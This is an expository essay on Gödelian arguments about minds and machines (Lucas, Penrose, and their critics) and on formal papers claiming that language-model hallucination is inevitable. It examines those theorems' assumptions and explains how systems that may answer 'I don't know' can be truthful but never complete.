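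That reply is fair. If step 4 held for every machine that could be a model of the mind, the conclusion would follow. But a program can work out what G is for any theory, so doing this takes no special insight. The argument therefore depends on whether people can see that G is true.

The logician Hartley Rogers tried to get around step 1 by imagining a machine that provisionally accepts unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and drops any that turn out to cause a contradiction. Lucas objects that the machine might accept the negation of its Gödel sentence, which is false but causes no contradiction. He also claims that Gödel's method still applies to this machine because, like any other machine, it follows rules.

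The first objection is right, but the second skips a step. Suppose that the machine goes through the sentences of arithmetic in order, accepts each one, and switches to its negation if it later finds a conflict with the axioms or with earlier sentences that it still accepts. If the axioms are consistent, it changes its answer on any given sentence only finitely often, and its final answers form a consistent and complete theory. Gödel's theorem allows this because no program can list the final answers. The machine may later change an answer it gives now. By Tarski's theorem, some of the final answers are false, because arithmetic can define the set of final answers but not the set of truths.

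### Knowing that the machine is consistent

The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that Gödel's proof shows only that if T is consistent, then G is true. T can prove that as well, because Gödel's proof is simple enough to carry out inside T. To assert G itself, which T cannot prove, Lucas would have to know that T is consistent. If T is complicated enough to model a mind, he may have no way of finding out.

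In *Satan stultified* (1968, reprinted 2003), Lucas sets out the step that Putnam rejected, from "I can see that, if T is consistent, G is true" to "If T is consistent, I can see that G is true". The same step fails in everyday cases. I can see that if my lottery ticket has the winning number, it will win, but it doesn't follow that if it has the winning number, I can see that it will win.

Lucas replies that his opponent supplies the missing premise, that T is consistent. Anyone who claims that T is equivalent to Lucas's mind has to concede this, since an inconsistent theory proves everything and would be a hopeless model of a mind. Lucas can then conclude that G is true. In a 1990 lecture, *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (reprinted 2003), he compares this to an examination in two stages. The opponent must first certify that a machine is consistent, and every machine that passes this stage fails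 the second because it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.

But a machine given the same tip, that T is consistent, can accept it as a new premise and derive G. Lucas would say that this makes it a different machine. By that standard, hearing the tip also makes Lucas a different person from the one T was supposed to model.

Lucas could instead argue that he knows himself to be consistent, so any machine equivalent to him must be consistent too. He admits that people contradict themselves, but he calls these contradictions mistakes rather than policies, because people withdraw them when they notice them. He adds that if people were inconsistent systems, they would be willing to assert anything.

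This last point assumes that people draw every conclusion that follows from their beliefs. Someone can hold two contradictory beliefs for years without putting them together, and so can a program. Corrections can also be slow. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the computer scientist Drew McDermott gave the example of Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. Lucas eventually describes belief in his own consistency as partly a decision and partly an act of faith. That may be a reasonable attitude, but it does not prove that he is consistent.

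Krajewski (2020) stresses how general the case against Lucas is, and one general argument is short. Suppose that Lucas's method is a program that works for every machine, so that for every consistent theory it outputs a sentence which that theory cannot prove. Let all the sentences that the program outputs be the axioms of a new theory. If the new theory were consistent, the program would output a sentence that the theory cannot prove. But this sentence is one of the theory's axioms, so the theory can prove it. The new theory must therefore be inconsistent, which means that the program's outputs contradict one another.

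The problem comes from outputs about inconsistent theories, and no program can filter these theories out. Lucas answers that going beyond a theory is a skill that a mind can learn, even though nobody can write it down as a program. He concedes that he cannot prove this to a committed mechanist. His answer also assumes his main conclusion, that the mind can do something no program can.

### A machine that cannot tell which machine it is

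The philosopher Paul Benacerraf tried to find out what Lucas's argument does establish. Benacerraf (1967), in *God, the Devil, and Godel*, rebuilt it as an explicit proof about a program W. He derived a contradiction from three assumptions together:

- I can prove that W includes basic arithmetic.
- I can prove that everything W proves is something that I can prove, or that follows logically from what I can prove.
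- W proves everything that I can prove, along with its logical consequences.

Under the second assumption I can prove that W is consistent, because I can prove only truths. Under the third, W can then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem W is inconsistent after all. Lucas concludes that the third assumption is false, and that no machine can match him. Benacerraf points out that the second could be false instead, because I may be a machine whose program is too complicated for me to identify.

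A simpler case shows why it matters whether I can identify the program. Suppose program e outputs exactly those numbers n for which I can prove "program n never outputs n". Suppose too that I can prove only truths, and that I know both facts. Post's reasoning then shows me that program e never outputs e. But I have now proved this, so program e must output e, which is a contradiction.

Now suppose I know only that some program makes this list. I can still conclude that this program, whichever it is, never outputs its own number. But I haven't proved that about program e in particular, because I don't know that e is that program. So e doesn't have to be on the list, and the contradiction disappears.

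Lucas replied that the claim "you are a machine, but nobody can say which" is too empty to be worth believing. He also argued that it is incoherent to claim that some program fits him when he can show that each particular program does not. This second reply again assumes that he can tell which programs are consistent.

A theorem by the logician Timothy Carlson also counts against the charge of incoherence. In the 1980s William Reinhardt studied an ideal knower who knows only truths, knows whatever follows from what he knows, and knows these facts about himself. Reinhardt showed that such a knower cannot know, of a particular program, that it lists what he knows. He conjectured that the knower could still consistently know that some such program exists, and Carlson proved this in 2000. An ideal knower can therefore be a machine and know that he is one, as long as he does not know which machine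 he is.

Benacerraf notes that if I am a machine, I could not fully recognise a copy of myself. If I were shown its program, I could not prove both that it includes basic arithmetic and that I can prove everything it can. This limits what I can prove, but a scientist could still collect strong evidence about which program a brain runs.

### Turning the argument on its author

C. H. Whiteley, replying to Lucas in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), said that he was not defending mechanism but doubted that "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" could settle the issue. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his counterexample, "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, but everyone else can see that it is true and say so.

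By the standard of step 5, everyone else can do something that Lucas cannot, but nobody would conclude that they have a different kind of mind from his. Lucas fails because the sentence is about him, just as any truthful S, human or machine, must fail to assert "S will never assert this sentence."

Lucas's defenders can object that Whiteley's sentence is in English and resembles the liar sentence, whereas Gödel's is ordinary arithmetic. This difference is real and may mean that Whiteley's sentence has no clear truth value. But it doesn't restore step 5, because a system's failure to assert a sentence tailored to it is weak evidence about its general abilities.

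Lucas's argument also idealizes the mind. As the philosopher David Boyer pointed out, real people die after producing a finite number of statements, and a program could store them all. Lucas replies that the question is what a living person could go on to do, not what he has done by the time he dies. This is reasonable if the machine is idealized in the same way. But when critics say that a machine's Gödel sentence might be too long for anyone to work out, Lucas allows the person help from other mathematicians while limiting the machine to the axioms it started with.

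### Penrose's two arguments

Penrose's first book on the subject, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), contains an argument close to Lucas's but based on Turing's theorem. He was more careful in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), which begins by arguing that human mathematicians do not find truths using an algorithm they could know to be sound. Chalmers (1995) accepts this conclusion in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*. Mathematicians could still be machines if their algorithm were unsound, or if it were sound but they could not tell that it was.

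Penrose finds the second possibility implausible. If the algorithm were a set of axioms and rules, he argues, mathematicians would recognise each axiom as true and each rule as valid, since they rely on them all the time. Chalmers objects that the algorithm might be a simulation of a whole brain. One can convert such a program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the brain, and nobody could tell by inspection whether they are valid. The neural networks that proved new theorems in 2026 are similarly opaque.

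Penrose (1996) replies that this algorithm would have to settle questions beyond the reach of the standard axioms of set theory. Settling such questions was of no use to our ancestors, so it is hard to see how natural selection could have produced the algorithm. He thinks selection favoured a general capacity for understanding instead. That seems likely, but a general capacity could also be computational and later prove useful for set theory.

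Penrose also replies to the objection that human mathematicians make mistakes. He argues that they can correct their mistakes by reference to an ideal standard of proof, and asks how programs could have access to a standard that no program fully captures. But a program can approach such a standard. For example, a program can list the programs that halt as it finds them, and guess that all those not yet listed run forever. Its guess about each program eventually becomes correct and stays correct, even though no program can decide whether any given program halts.

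Some of the disagreement comes from loose terms. In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995), Feferman reviewed *Shadows of the Mind* and found several technical errors. One was that Penrose sometimes called a system "sound" if all its statements that a program never halts are true, and sometimes only if all its statements are true. Penrose accepted the correction and said that the first sense was enough for his argument. Geoffrey LaForte, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued more broadly in 1998 that Penrose's case depends on shifting between precise and imprecise senses of its key terms, and that any similar argument will fail in the same way.

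The second argument in *Shadows of the Mind* avoids the claim that mathematicians could check their own algorithm. As Penrose restates it, a mathematician supposes that a theory F captures every method of proof available to people, an assumption abbreviated as "I am F". These methods are sound, so F must be sound, and so must F′, which is F plus the assumption "I am F". The Gödel sentence of F′ would then be true, and F′ could not prove it. But the mathematician has just worked out that it is true, using only F's methods and the assumption "I am F", and F′ was supposed to include everything that can be worked out this way. The mathematician concludes that he is not F, and the same reasoning applies to any other theory.

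### Believing in one's own soundness

Chalmers found no obvious flaw in this argument at first. He then noticed, following a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, that one of its assumptions causes a contradiction without any help from the others. The assumption is that we know we are sound, and even the weaker belief that we are consistent is enough. He considers a system that can do basic arithmetic and reason about its own beliefs, and makes four assumptions about it:

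1. If it can assert something, it can assert that it believes it.
2. It can assert that if it believes A and believes "if A, then B", it also believes B.
3. It can assert that if it believes something, it believes that it believes it.
4. It can assert that it does not believe a contradiction.

The diagonalization lemma supplies a sentence K that amounts to "I do not believe K". If the system believed K, it would believe both that it believes K and that it does not, which is a contradiction. The system can follow this reasoning, and since it asserts that it believes no contradiction, it concludes that it does not believe K. But that is what K amounts to, so the system now asserts K and therefore believes it, which means that it believes a contradiction.

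This derivation does not require the system to be a program, so a mind with powers beyond any computer would run into the same contradiction if it met the four assumptions. Chalmers concludes that Penrose blamed the wrong assumption, and that we must give up our certainty that we are sound but can still hold that we are machines. Benacerraf had ended his paper with a similar derivation, which starts from the principle that whatever I can prove is true. He admitted that this derivation also cast doubt on his own reconstruction.

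Carlson's ideal knower knows that whatever he knows is true, yet he is consistent because his language is more limited. He can attach "I know that" to a sentence, but he has no general way of saying "I know the sentence with code number n", so he cannot construct K.

Penrose defends his argument with a different restriction. He imagines a system that asserts every true statement of the form "this program never halts" and nothing else. It can privately believe that all its assertions are true. K does not have the required form, so the system never asserts it, and no contradiction arises.

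This shows that some kinds of self-trust are safe, but Penrose's argument seems to need a riskier kind. His mathematician relies on conclusions such as "If I am F, then this program never halts", and trusts that all of them are correct. These conclusions are about which theory he is as well as whether a program halts, so they fall outside the restriction. Koellner's 2018 papers support this diagnosis. He built a formal system with notions of truth and proof flexible enough to express Penrose's second argument, and found that the argument fails in it.

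### Four questions for arguments about AI

These debates suggest four questions to ask when someone uses the theorems to show what an AI system cannot do.

1. Does the argument show that the system is sound, or merely assume it? A system that sometimes asserts falsehoods may well assert its own Gödel sentence, and then the theorem gives no contrast between it and a person.
2. Does the same limit bind the human? One test is to replace "the AI system" with the name of a careful mathematician. If the argument still works, it does not reveal a weakness peculiar to AI.
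3. Does the argument treat a limit on all cases as a limit on the cases that matter? Lucas concedes that the question that defeats his machine is trivial. For his purpose this is harmless, since a single difference would be enough. Someone who wants reliable answers about medicine, however, loses nothing if the system abstains on its own Gödel sentence.
4. Does the argument compare an idealised system with a real one? A program that reasons forever from fixed axioms is very different from a product that makes mistakes, looks things up and receives updates. A mathematician with unlimited time who corrects every error is just as far from a tired expert answering a question at the end of the day.

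## Have language models been proved unable to avoid falsehood?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination from language models in the real world. Given any model, they construct a set of correct answers that makes the model wrong, much as Lucas, in his game, finds a sentence that defeats whatever machine his opponent names. Their theorems are correct, but their conclusion about real-world models doesn't follow from them.

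### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is usually a plausible false statement by a language model, but Xu and colleagues define it more broadly. They treat a language model as any program that takes a string of text and always returns a string. A ground truth is a function f that gives the only correct output, f(s), for each string s. The model is trained on strings and their correct outputs, one pair at a time, so it passes through a series of stages. It hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage, its output differs from f(s) for at least one string s.

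A model therefore hallucinates if its output differs from f's on even one of infinitely many strings. The output need not be false. If f's output for "What is the capital of France?" is "Paris", then "It's Paris" is a hallucination. "I don't know" is also a hallucination wherever f gives a different output. To avoid hallucinating by this definition, a model must always answer and never be wrong, which is the strongest guarantee a builder could offer. Xu and colleagues ask whether any model, given enough training, could meet this standard whatever the ground truth is.

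### The diagonal table

The proof starts with a list of models that some program can produce. Xu and colleagues put every training stage of every model into one long sequence, h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and do the same with all possible strings, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define the ground truth by

f(sᵢ) = Δ(hᵢ(sᵢ)),

where Δ is any computable rule that returns a different string from the one it receives, such as the next string in the sequence. Model h₀ is then wrong on s₀, h₁ is wrong on s₁, and every other model in the sequence is wrong on the string with its own number.

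Here is a small version with yes-or-no questions. Δ turns "yes" into "no" and anything else into "yes". The outputs on the diagonal are in bold.

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 1 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 2 | no | yes | **I don't know** |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

The models learn from f and f depends on the models, but the order of the sequence keeps this from being circular. The model in row k has trained on at most the first k strings, whose correct outputs are already fixed. So the construction always sets the correct answer to the next question after the model has answered it. More training gives the model more of the earlier answers, but the construction can still make the next correct answer differ from the model's.

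Theorem 1 is that every model in such a list hallucinates with respect to this f. For Theorem 2, Xu and colleagues make f(sᵢ) differ from the outputs of models h₀ through hᵢ on sᵢ. Model h₅ is then wrong on s₅ and every later string, and each model is likewise wrong infinitely often. Theorem 3 applies both results to a list of one model's training stages, so for every model there is a computable ground truth on which it is wrong infinitely often, however long it trains.

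Xu and colleagues also prove a version about rankings. A model learns how some items compare with one another, and must then say whether one new item ranks below another new item. If it answers "yes", the proof makes the correct answer "no", and vice versa. If you know only how ten films rank, you can't work out the order of two unfamiliar ones, so the sensible answer is "I don't know". Under the theorem, that answer is a hallucination. When the researchers tested real models on rankings, however, they accepted "unknown" as a success for questions about new items.

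### A jar of beans

One question is enough to show the central idea. Suppose a system must say whether a sealed jar contains an even or an odd number of beans. If it answers "even" or "odd", it is wrong in the possible world where the other answer is correct. If it answers "I don't know", it fails to match the correct output in both worlds. So whatever the system answers, it hallucinates in some possible world.

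This argument doesn't depend on the system being a program, since it applies equally to a careful mathematician. It also doesn't show that the question is hard, because for any single question, some trivial program gives the right answer.

The infinite version is similar. Since f is computable, some program computes it. For each string sᵢ, this program runs hᵢ on sᵢ and applies Δ to the output. By Xu and colleagues' definition, this program is itself a language model, and it never hallucinates with respect to f. The proof shows only that it was not on the original list. We could add it to the list and construct a new ground truth that differs from every model on the longer list, much as Lucas finds a new Gödel sentence for a machine after adding the old one to its axioms.

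*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) constructs a single ground truth on which every program is wrong infinitely often. No program can compute such a ground truth, because a program that did would never be wrong about it.

### From a constructed world to this one

Xu and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable in reality because their formal world is part of the real world and real language models are among the models they consider. That conclusion also requires the facts of the real world to be the ones constructed to defeat the model in question. The theorem shows that each model fails on some ground truth, which may not resemble ours.

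The proof of Theorem 2 constructs a world in which a given model is wrong on all but finitely many strings. The construction doesn't depend on what the strings mean, so it may make "12" the only correct output for "3 + 8". A calculator would fail in such a world too, but nobody would conclude that calculators can't be trusted to add.

Some real questions have answers that no program can compute. Xu and colleagues mention the halting problem and the problem of whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another. Turing's theorem and related results already show that a model that always answers such questions will sometimes be wrong. This argument is better because it uses actual facts, but it doesn't apply to models that may abstain.

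Xu and colleagues note that a model that never answers never hallucinates, although this departs from their formal definition. They also allow a model to refuse any number of questions, but they write that if it ever answers one outside its training data, "it will hallucinate in some formal world". This is true even of a model that answers "11" to "3 + 8", and it is no reason to doubt that answer.

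They also exempt models that use databases, search engines or calculators, because these tools supply information about f that was not in the training examples. This works only if the tool has the right information about that particular f. A model with a fixed database is still a program, only a larger one, so the diagonal construction can produce an f that it gets wrong too.

A theorem in the paper's appendix shows that if a program can list a set of possible ground truths, all computable, then some model can learn any member of the set perfectly from finitely many examples. The model can do this by going through the list and using the first function that fits every example so far. Each wrong function ahead of the right one will conflict with some example, and the model then drops it. The negative result therefore depends on placing almost no restrictions on the ground truth. With a suitable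 restriction, a model can in principle learn the ground truth perfectly, although it may never know that it has finished.

The experiments in the paper don't illustrate the theorems either. Between December 2023 and May 2024, Xu and colleagues asked five models, including two versions of GPT-4, to list every string of a given length made of the letters a and b. None could list all 128 strings of length seven. Xu and colleagues connect this with a limit on running time, because the number of strings doubles with each extra letter, and a model whose running time grows more slowly must eventually fail. But the full answer for length seven has only 896 characters, and one of the models could handle 128,000 tokens, so running time can hardly explain the failure.

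All five models also failed to return the fifth character of a 256-character string. Xu and colleagues give this as an example of a task that a model can learn perfectly. They infer that the models had not reached the theoretical limits of their abilities. That inference seems right, and it implies that something other than those limits caused the errors.

### From unpredictable to unreliable

Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024), in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, rely on the halting problem instead of an invented ground truth. They argue that hallucination is possible at every stage of a model's operation: in its training data, in finding facts, in understanding the user's intention, in generating text and in checking the result.

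Their argument about generating text goes as follows:

1. Language models of the usual kind, transformers, can simulate any Turing machine.
2. So no program can determine, for every model and input, whether the model will ever stop generating text.
3. So a model cannot know in advance what it will generate.
4. So it can generate anything at all, including hallucinations.

The fourth step does not follow. A program can list the theorems of Peano arithmetic, and no program can predict, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether that sentence will ever appear on the list. Yet if Peano arithmetic is sound, the list will never contain a falsehood.

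The earlier steps are also weaker when applied to models in actual use. As Xu and colleagues note, text generation in practice ends at a special stopping token or after a fixed number of steps. Anyone can therefore run such a model to find out whether it stops. A system can also write a draft, check it and show the user only what passes, so it doesn't need to predict its own output to check it.

A simpler argument supports the conclusion of step 4. Many language models choose each word at random, giving every word in their vocabulary some positive probability, so any text has some chance of appearing. But this argument doesn't depend on the halting problem, and the chance may be extremely small. A builder can also remove that chance, for example by making the model always choose the most probable word or by blocking text that fails a check.

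The argument about finding facts has a different flaw. Banerjee and colleagues define the problem as determining, for any Turing machine and any string, whether the machine accepts that string and no other. This problem is undecidable, although their proof overlooks machines that accept the string along with others. The proof is easy to repair by first altering the machine so that it rejects every other string. But the result is about judging arbitrary machines, and it doesn't show that any particular machine fails to find a fact in a database. A program that looks up words in a stored dictionary, for example, can return the right entry every time.

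Other stages of the argument depend largely on how hallucination is defined. To show that no training data can be complete, Banerjee and colleagues consider a model that says its database is missing some true facts. They count this statement as a hallucination even if it is true, because the model cannot verify it from the database. But if the statement is true, a model could make it and still be truthful. In the argument about fact-checking, they imagine an ideal model and count any output that differs from the ideal model's output by even a single character as a hallucination.

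They illustrate all these points with one prompt. It asks a model to write a five-word sentence and to keep adding announcements in front of it that state how many words remain. As they read it, the full response would have to start infinitely far back. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all gave faulty responses. But nobody could write the response the prompt asks for, and a model could truthfully have replied that the task is impossible.

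### When refusing counts as failing

*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence), extends the diagonal argument to models that sample their outputs at random. For each model in a list, they take one question and find the model's most probable output. They then define every other possible output as correct, including gibberish, and that one as wrong.

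The resulting error may be tiny, because the proof guarantees only that the wrong output has a probability of at least one divided by the number of possible outputs. If outputs can be 100 words long and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, this minimum is less than 1 in 10^469. If length is unlimited, the number of possible outputs is infinite and the minimum is zero.

Wang and colleagues also describe their list as exhaustive, while claiming that the ground truth is computable. These claims can't both be true, because a program that could compute the ground truth could also pick a correct output for every question. That program would be a model on the list, so its output would have to be wrong on its own question. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only lists that a program can produce.

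A second theorem in the paper uses real facts about whether programs halt. Wang and colleagues prove that every model fails on infinitely many of these questions. If a model failed on only finitely many, we could store the right answers to those in a table, and the model and the table together would decide halting, which Turing proved impossible. The argument is sound, but it counts a model as failing whenever it gives the correct answer too low a probability. On this measure, a model that always replies "I don't know" scores as badly as one that is confidently wrong. Wang and colleagues say that a model facing such questions must "guess or refuse", and they treat both as leading to hallucination.

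Wang and colleagues then propose what they call an absolute escape. They model a system that retrieves documents as a machine with an oracle, an outside source that supplies the correct answer to any question. They define the ground truth as whatever the oracle answers, so a model that repeats the oracle is never wrong. A real document store is not an oracle because it can contain mistakes, though retrieval can still help a great deal. In their own experiment, a system that relied on retrieval was right about 98.6% of the time, and scored 76.5% on a test of robustness after they corrupted 15% of the data.

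At least one impossibility result in this literature does not rest on computability. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, describes a language model as an auction in which internal components compete to influence the answer. He proves that when the components contest a fact they all hold, no way of combining them can have four desirable properties at once, one of which is that the components report their knowledge truthfully. He also draws a comparison with Gödel, but presents it as a speculative analogy that his theorems neither depend on nor imply. He defines hallucination as having more confidence than the components justify, so a true answer can still be a hallucination.

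### A database and a calculator

A single language model that never states falsehoods would disprove the claim that all of them must. OpenAI describes one. It uses a database to answer a fixed set of questions, such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", and a calculator to do well-formed calculations, such as "3 + 8". It replies "I don't know" to everything else.

This system never states a falsehood, provided that the database contains no errors and the calculator works. It is also a program that returns a string for every input, which makes it a language model in Xu and colleagues' sense, so their theorems apply to it. But its supposed hallucinations are either replies of "I don't know", which are not false statements about the subject of the question, or answers such as "11", which are wrong only in worlds where 3 + 8 is something else.

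The disputed claim was about all models, including future ones of any design, so this example counts even though it is arguably not a language model in the usual sense. It can't write an essay or answer a question phrased in an unexpected way, which does limit its usefulness. The example also doesn't show how much a system can answer before errors become hard to avoid.

OpenAI titles its section on the example "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". Base models have only learned to predict text, and OpenAI has a separate, statistical argument that they will make errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of this work published in Nature, concludes that hallucination results from how developers train and evaluate models and is not an inherent deficiency.

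### Infinitely many errors, almost never

Suzuki and colleagues accept that a model may be wrong on infinitely many inputs, and ask how often users would encounter one of them. Suppose users ask question 1 with probability 1/2, question 2 with probability 1/4, question 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. A system that is right on the first 20 questions and wrong on all the others makes infinitely many errors, but the probability that a user asks a question it gets wrong is 1/2^20, or about one in a million.

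They prove that, for every ground truth and every distribution of questions, a suitable training method can make the probability of hallucination as small as you like, given enough good training data. This holds even if the ground truth is uncomputable, and even for the one they constructed so that every program fails on infinitely many inputs. The two theorems are consistent because one concerns the number of inputs on which a model fails and the other concerns the total probability of those inputs.

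The method in the proof is memorisation. It stores each question in the training data with its answer, returns that answer when a user asks the same question, and returns an empty string for any other question. Since finitely many questions account for almost all of the probability, enough training data will almost certainly cover nearly everything that users ask.

The proof assumes that every answer in the training data is acceptable, which Suzuki and colleagues admit is a strong assumption in practice. They say it would essentially be enough for the most frequent answer to each question to be acceptable. The proof also assumes that the questions in the training data come from the same distribution as those users will ask. Someone who looks for questions the system has not seen will easily find them.

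The amount of data needed is a bigger obstacle, because the number of examples that guarantees success grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, there are more than 4 × 10^28 possible strings of up to 20 characters. Most are gibberish, but the theorem makes no assumption about which strings are meaningful.

Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, for any training method with too few examples, some ground truth and distribution produce an average error rate of at least one half. The number of examples needed to avoid this result grows exponentially, and deciding in advance how much data is enough requires knowing something about how common long questions are. They conclude that real systems must exploit regularities in language and the world to succeed with a practical amount of data.

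If its training data is clean, the memorising system never states a falsehood, because every one of its "hallucinations" is an empty string. In that respect it resembles the database and calculator, and the theorem could equally be read as a limit on how often it has to abstain.

Suzuki and colleagues argue that if hallucination is a practical problem, the cause must lie in the data or the algorithm, not in a diagonal argument. Their theorem shows that the diagonal argument cannot explain a high error rate, but not that anyone could collect data good enough to remove the errors. They also compare small error probabilities with those that engineers accept when compressing data, but grant that what counts as negligible depends on the application. A one-in-a-million error may be harmless in a film recommendation and unacceptable in a system that controls a dangerous machine.

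### How the result spread

As people repeated the theorems, they dropped the main condition, which is that the correct answers are chosen based on the model. Suzuki and colleagues cite a 2025 Wikipedia article that presents the theorems as a fundamental limitation of language models, and a journalist's article from the same year that says hallucinations "can't be stopped". Wang and colleagues, writing for specialists in 2026, credit Xu and colleagues with proving that hallucination is an innate limitation of any language model that is a deterministic Turing machine. Xu and colleagues encouraged this reading by dropping the condition themselves when they discuss the real world.

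With the condition restored, the remaining claim is that no fixed program is right in every conceivable world. A guarantee of truthfulness must therefore rest on some assumption about the world the system is in. For a calculator, the only assumption is that the rules of arithmetic hold. If a system answers questions about current events, the assumption includes the accuracy of its sources, which a proof about the program alone cannot establish.

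## What does a system lose if it may answer "I don't know"?

A system that may abstain can be made truthful by design. The builder chooses a sound theory, such as Peano arithmetic, and a time limit. Given a sentence in the theory's language, the system searches for a proof of the sentence or of its negation. It answers "true" if it proves the sentence, "false" if it proves the negation, and "I don't know" if it finds neither proof in time.

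This system never states a falsehood, however it searches for proofs. It could go through every string in order or use a language model to guess. In either case, an invalid proof fails the check and never reaches the user. A better search increases the system's coverage, which is the share of questions it answers.

The guarantee covers only the formal sentence, not any English explanation that comes with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 with a faulty proof, and asked it to write that proof in Lean. The faulty proof took the repeated root to be −1 instead of 1. The model returned a valid proof that used the correct roots, so the Lean proof passed the check even though the original argument was wrong.

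They found a subtler mismatch between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. One estimate in the written paper needs bounds on four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and is therefore weaker. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong, only that Lean did not check it.

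### Coverage can grow but never become complete

The builder can increase coverage by allowing more search time, since some sentences have only long proofs. But no program can calculate a sufficient search time for every sentence. If one could, the system could search for that long and determine whether the sentence had a proof, which would make halting decidable. So when the system stops without finding a proof, one may still exist.

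The builder can also choose a stronger theory. Set theory, for example, proves Goodstein's theorem, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove. But a stronger theory assumes more, and if one of the added axioms is false, the system may start to state falsehoods. Beyond a certain point, the builder can extend the system's coverage only by accepting less confidence that it is sound.

A builder can extend a system by using Post's method to calculate a truth the system misses, adding that truth, and repeating. Post also considered a program that does this automatically. The program can produce the whole infinite series of additions, but that series is another list, and the method finds a truth that is not on it. The method likewise finds a truth missed by any other mechanical procedure for extending a system.

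A truthful system misses more than a few oddities. Post's paper also contains a class of questions on which such a system must abstain about half the time or more. Each question is whether a number belongs to a certain set S, which is built from all the programs that list positive whole numbers. Program number i adds to S the first number on its list that is greater than 2i, if there is one.

A program can carry out this construction, so a system can eventually confirm every number in S. But S contains at least one number from every infinite list a program can produce, so no program can list infinitely many numbers that are all outside S. A truthful system can therefore answer "no" for only finitely many numbers.

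Yet "no" is the right answer for more than half of all numbers. Only the first n programs can put a number no larger than 2n + 2 into S, so at most n of the first 2n + 2 numbers are in S. The builder can store as many correct answers as they like, but the system's coverage still falls to a half or less as the numbers grow. Post designed S to be difficult, and nobody needs to know what is in it, but it shows that the loss from abstaining can be large as well as unavoidable.

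### A program that people can judge and the system cannot

The truths a system misses matter more if people can easily see them. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that a system can miss such truths, in a 2025 paper that appeared in 2026 at FORC, a symposium on responsible computing. They consider systems that either solve a problem or abstain, and that need not explain their answers. They call a system accurate if it is never wrong, and trusted if people assume it is accurate. A system that makes random choices is accurate only if every answer it might give is correct. A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

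Their main theorem is that no system that is accurate and trusted has human-level reasoning.

The first task is program verification. A system A reads a program and answers "well-behaved", meaning the program halts on every input, "not well-behaved", meaning it does not, or "don't know". If A always halts, the proof can use a program that runs A on the program's own text, loops forever if A answers "well-behaved", and otherwise stops. If A might run forever, this program might too.

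Panigrahy and Sharan get around this with a program called Gödel_program, which reads a record of A's work instead of running A. Its input consists of a program P and a text T, which is supposed to record every step of A's run on P. Gödel_program works as follows:

1. It checks whether T is a valid record of A running on P. If not, it stops.
2. It reads A's answer from the record. If the answer is anything other than "well-behaved", it stops.
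3. It checks whether P accepts this kind of input, a program together with a record. If not, it stops.
4. It runs P on the input (P, T), and outputs the word "Not" followed by P's output.

If A is accurate, Gödel_program halts on every input. The first three steps only examine finite texts, so they always finish. The fourth step runs P only if A has classified P as well-behaved, in which case P halts because A is accurate.

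But an accurate A cannot answer that Gödel_program is well-behaved. Suppose it did, and let R be the record of that run. If Gödel_program is given its own text and R as input, it passes the first three checks, and the fourth step runs Gödel_program on the same input again. It therefore keeps calling itself and never halts, so A's answer was false. An accurate A cannot answer "not well-behaved" either, because Gödel_program is well-behaved, so A never gives a definite answer.

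The second half of this proof works only if A is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan present it as a contradiction for any A, because the program's output would have to differ from itself, but a program that runs forever has no output. The theorem still holds because it already assumes that A is accurate.

People who trust A assume that it is accurate, so they can prove in a few lines that Gödel_program halts, a problem that A can never solve. Random choices don't help A, because if it had even a tiny chance of answering "well-behaved", a record of that answer would exist, and Gödel_program could receive it as input.

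Similar constructions work for other tasks. In planning, a system must find a series of moves that leads from a start to a goal, or show that there is none. Any program's run becomes a planning problem if we treat each step as a move and halting as the goal. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version of Rice's theorem for systems that always halt. They use a program that runs A to find out whether the program itself has some property, such as never entering a harmful state. The program then does the opposite of A's answer. This version also requires that running A does not by itself settle whether the program has the property.

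### Deadlines and margins of error

A system can find out whether a program halts within T steps by running it, but Panigrahy and Sharan show that an accurate, trusted system may need far longer than a person does. For such a system A, they construct a program that runs A on the question of whether the program itself halts within T steps. If A answers that it does not, the program stops after c more steps, where c is a small constant. Otherwise, the program loops forever.

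If A answered "does not halt within T steps" in at most T − c steps, the program would halt within T steps and the answer would be false. "Halts within T steps" would also be false, since the program would then loop. An accurate A that has at most T − c steps must therefore answer "don't know".

People who trust A to be accurate can still prove that the program does not halt within T steps, because it would do so only if A had said it would not, and then A would be wrong. This proof is just as short when T is a trillion as when it is a thousand, whereas A needs nearly T steps to reach the same answer. If A has more than T steps, it can run the program for T steps and correctly report that it has not halted by then. The program halts after that, too late to make the report false.

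The same limit applies to deciding whether one point in a network can be reached from another. If a program describes a network of about T points, a system may need nearly T steps to find that there is no path, even when a short proof of this exists.

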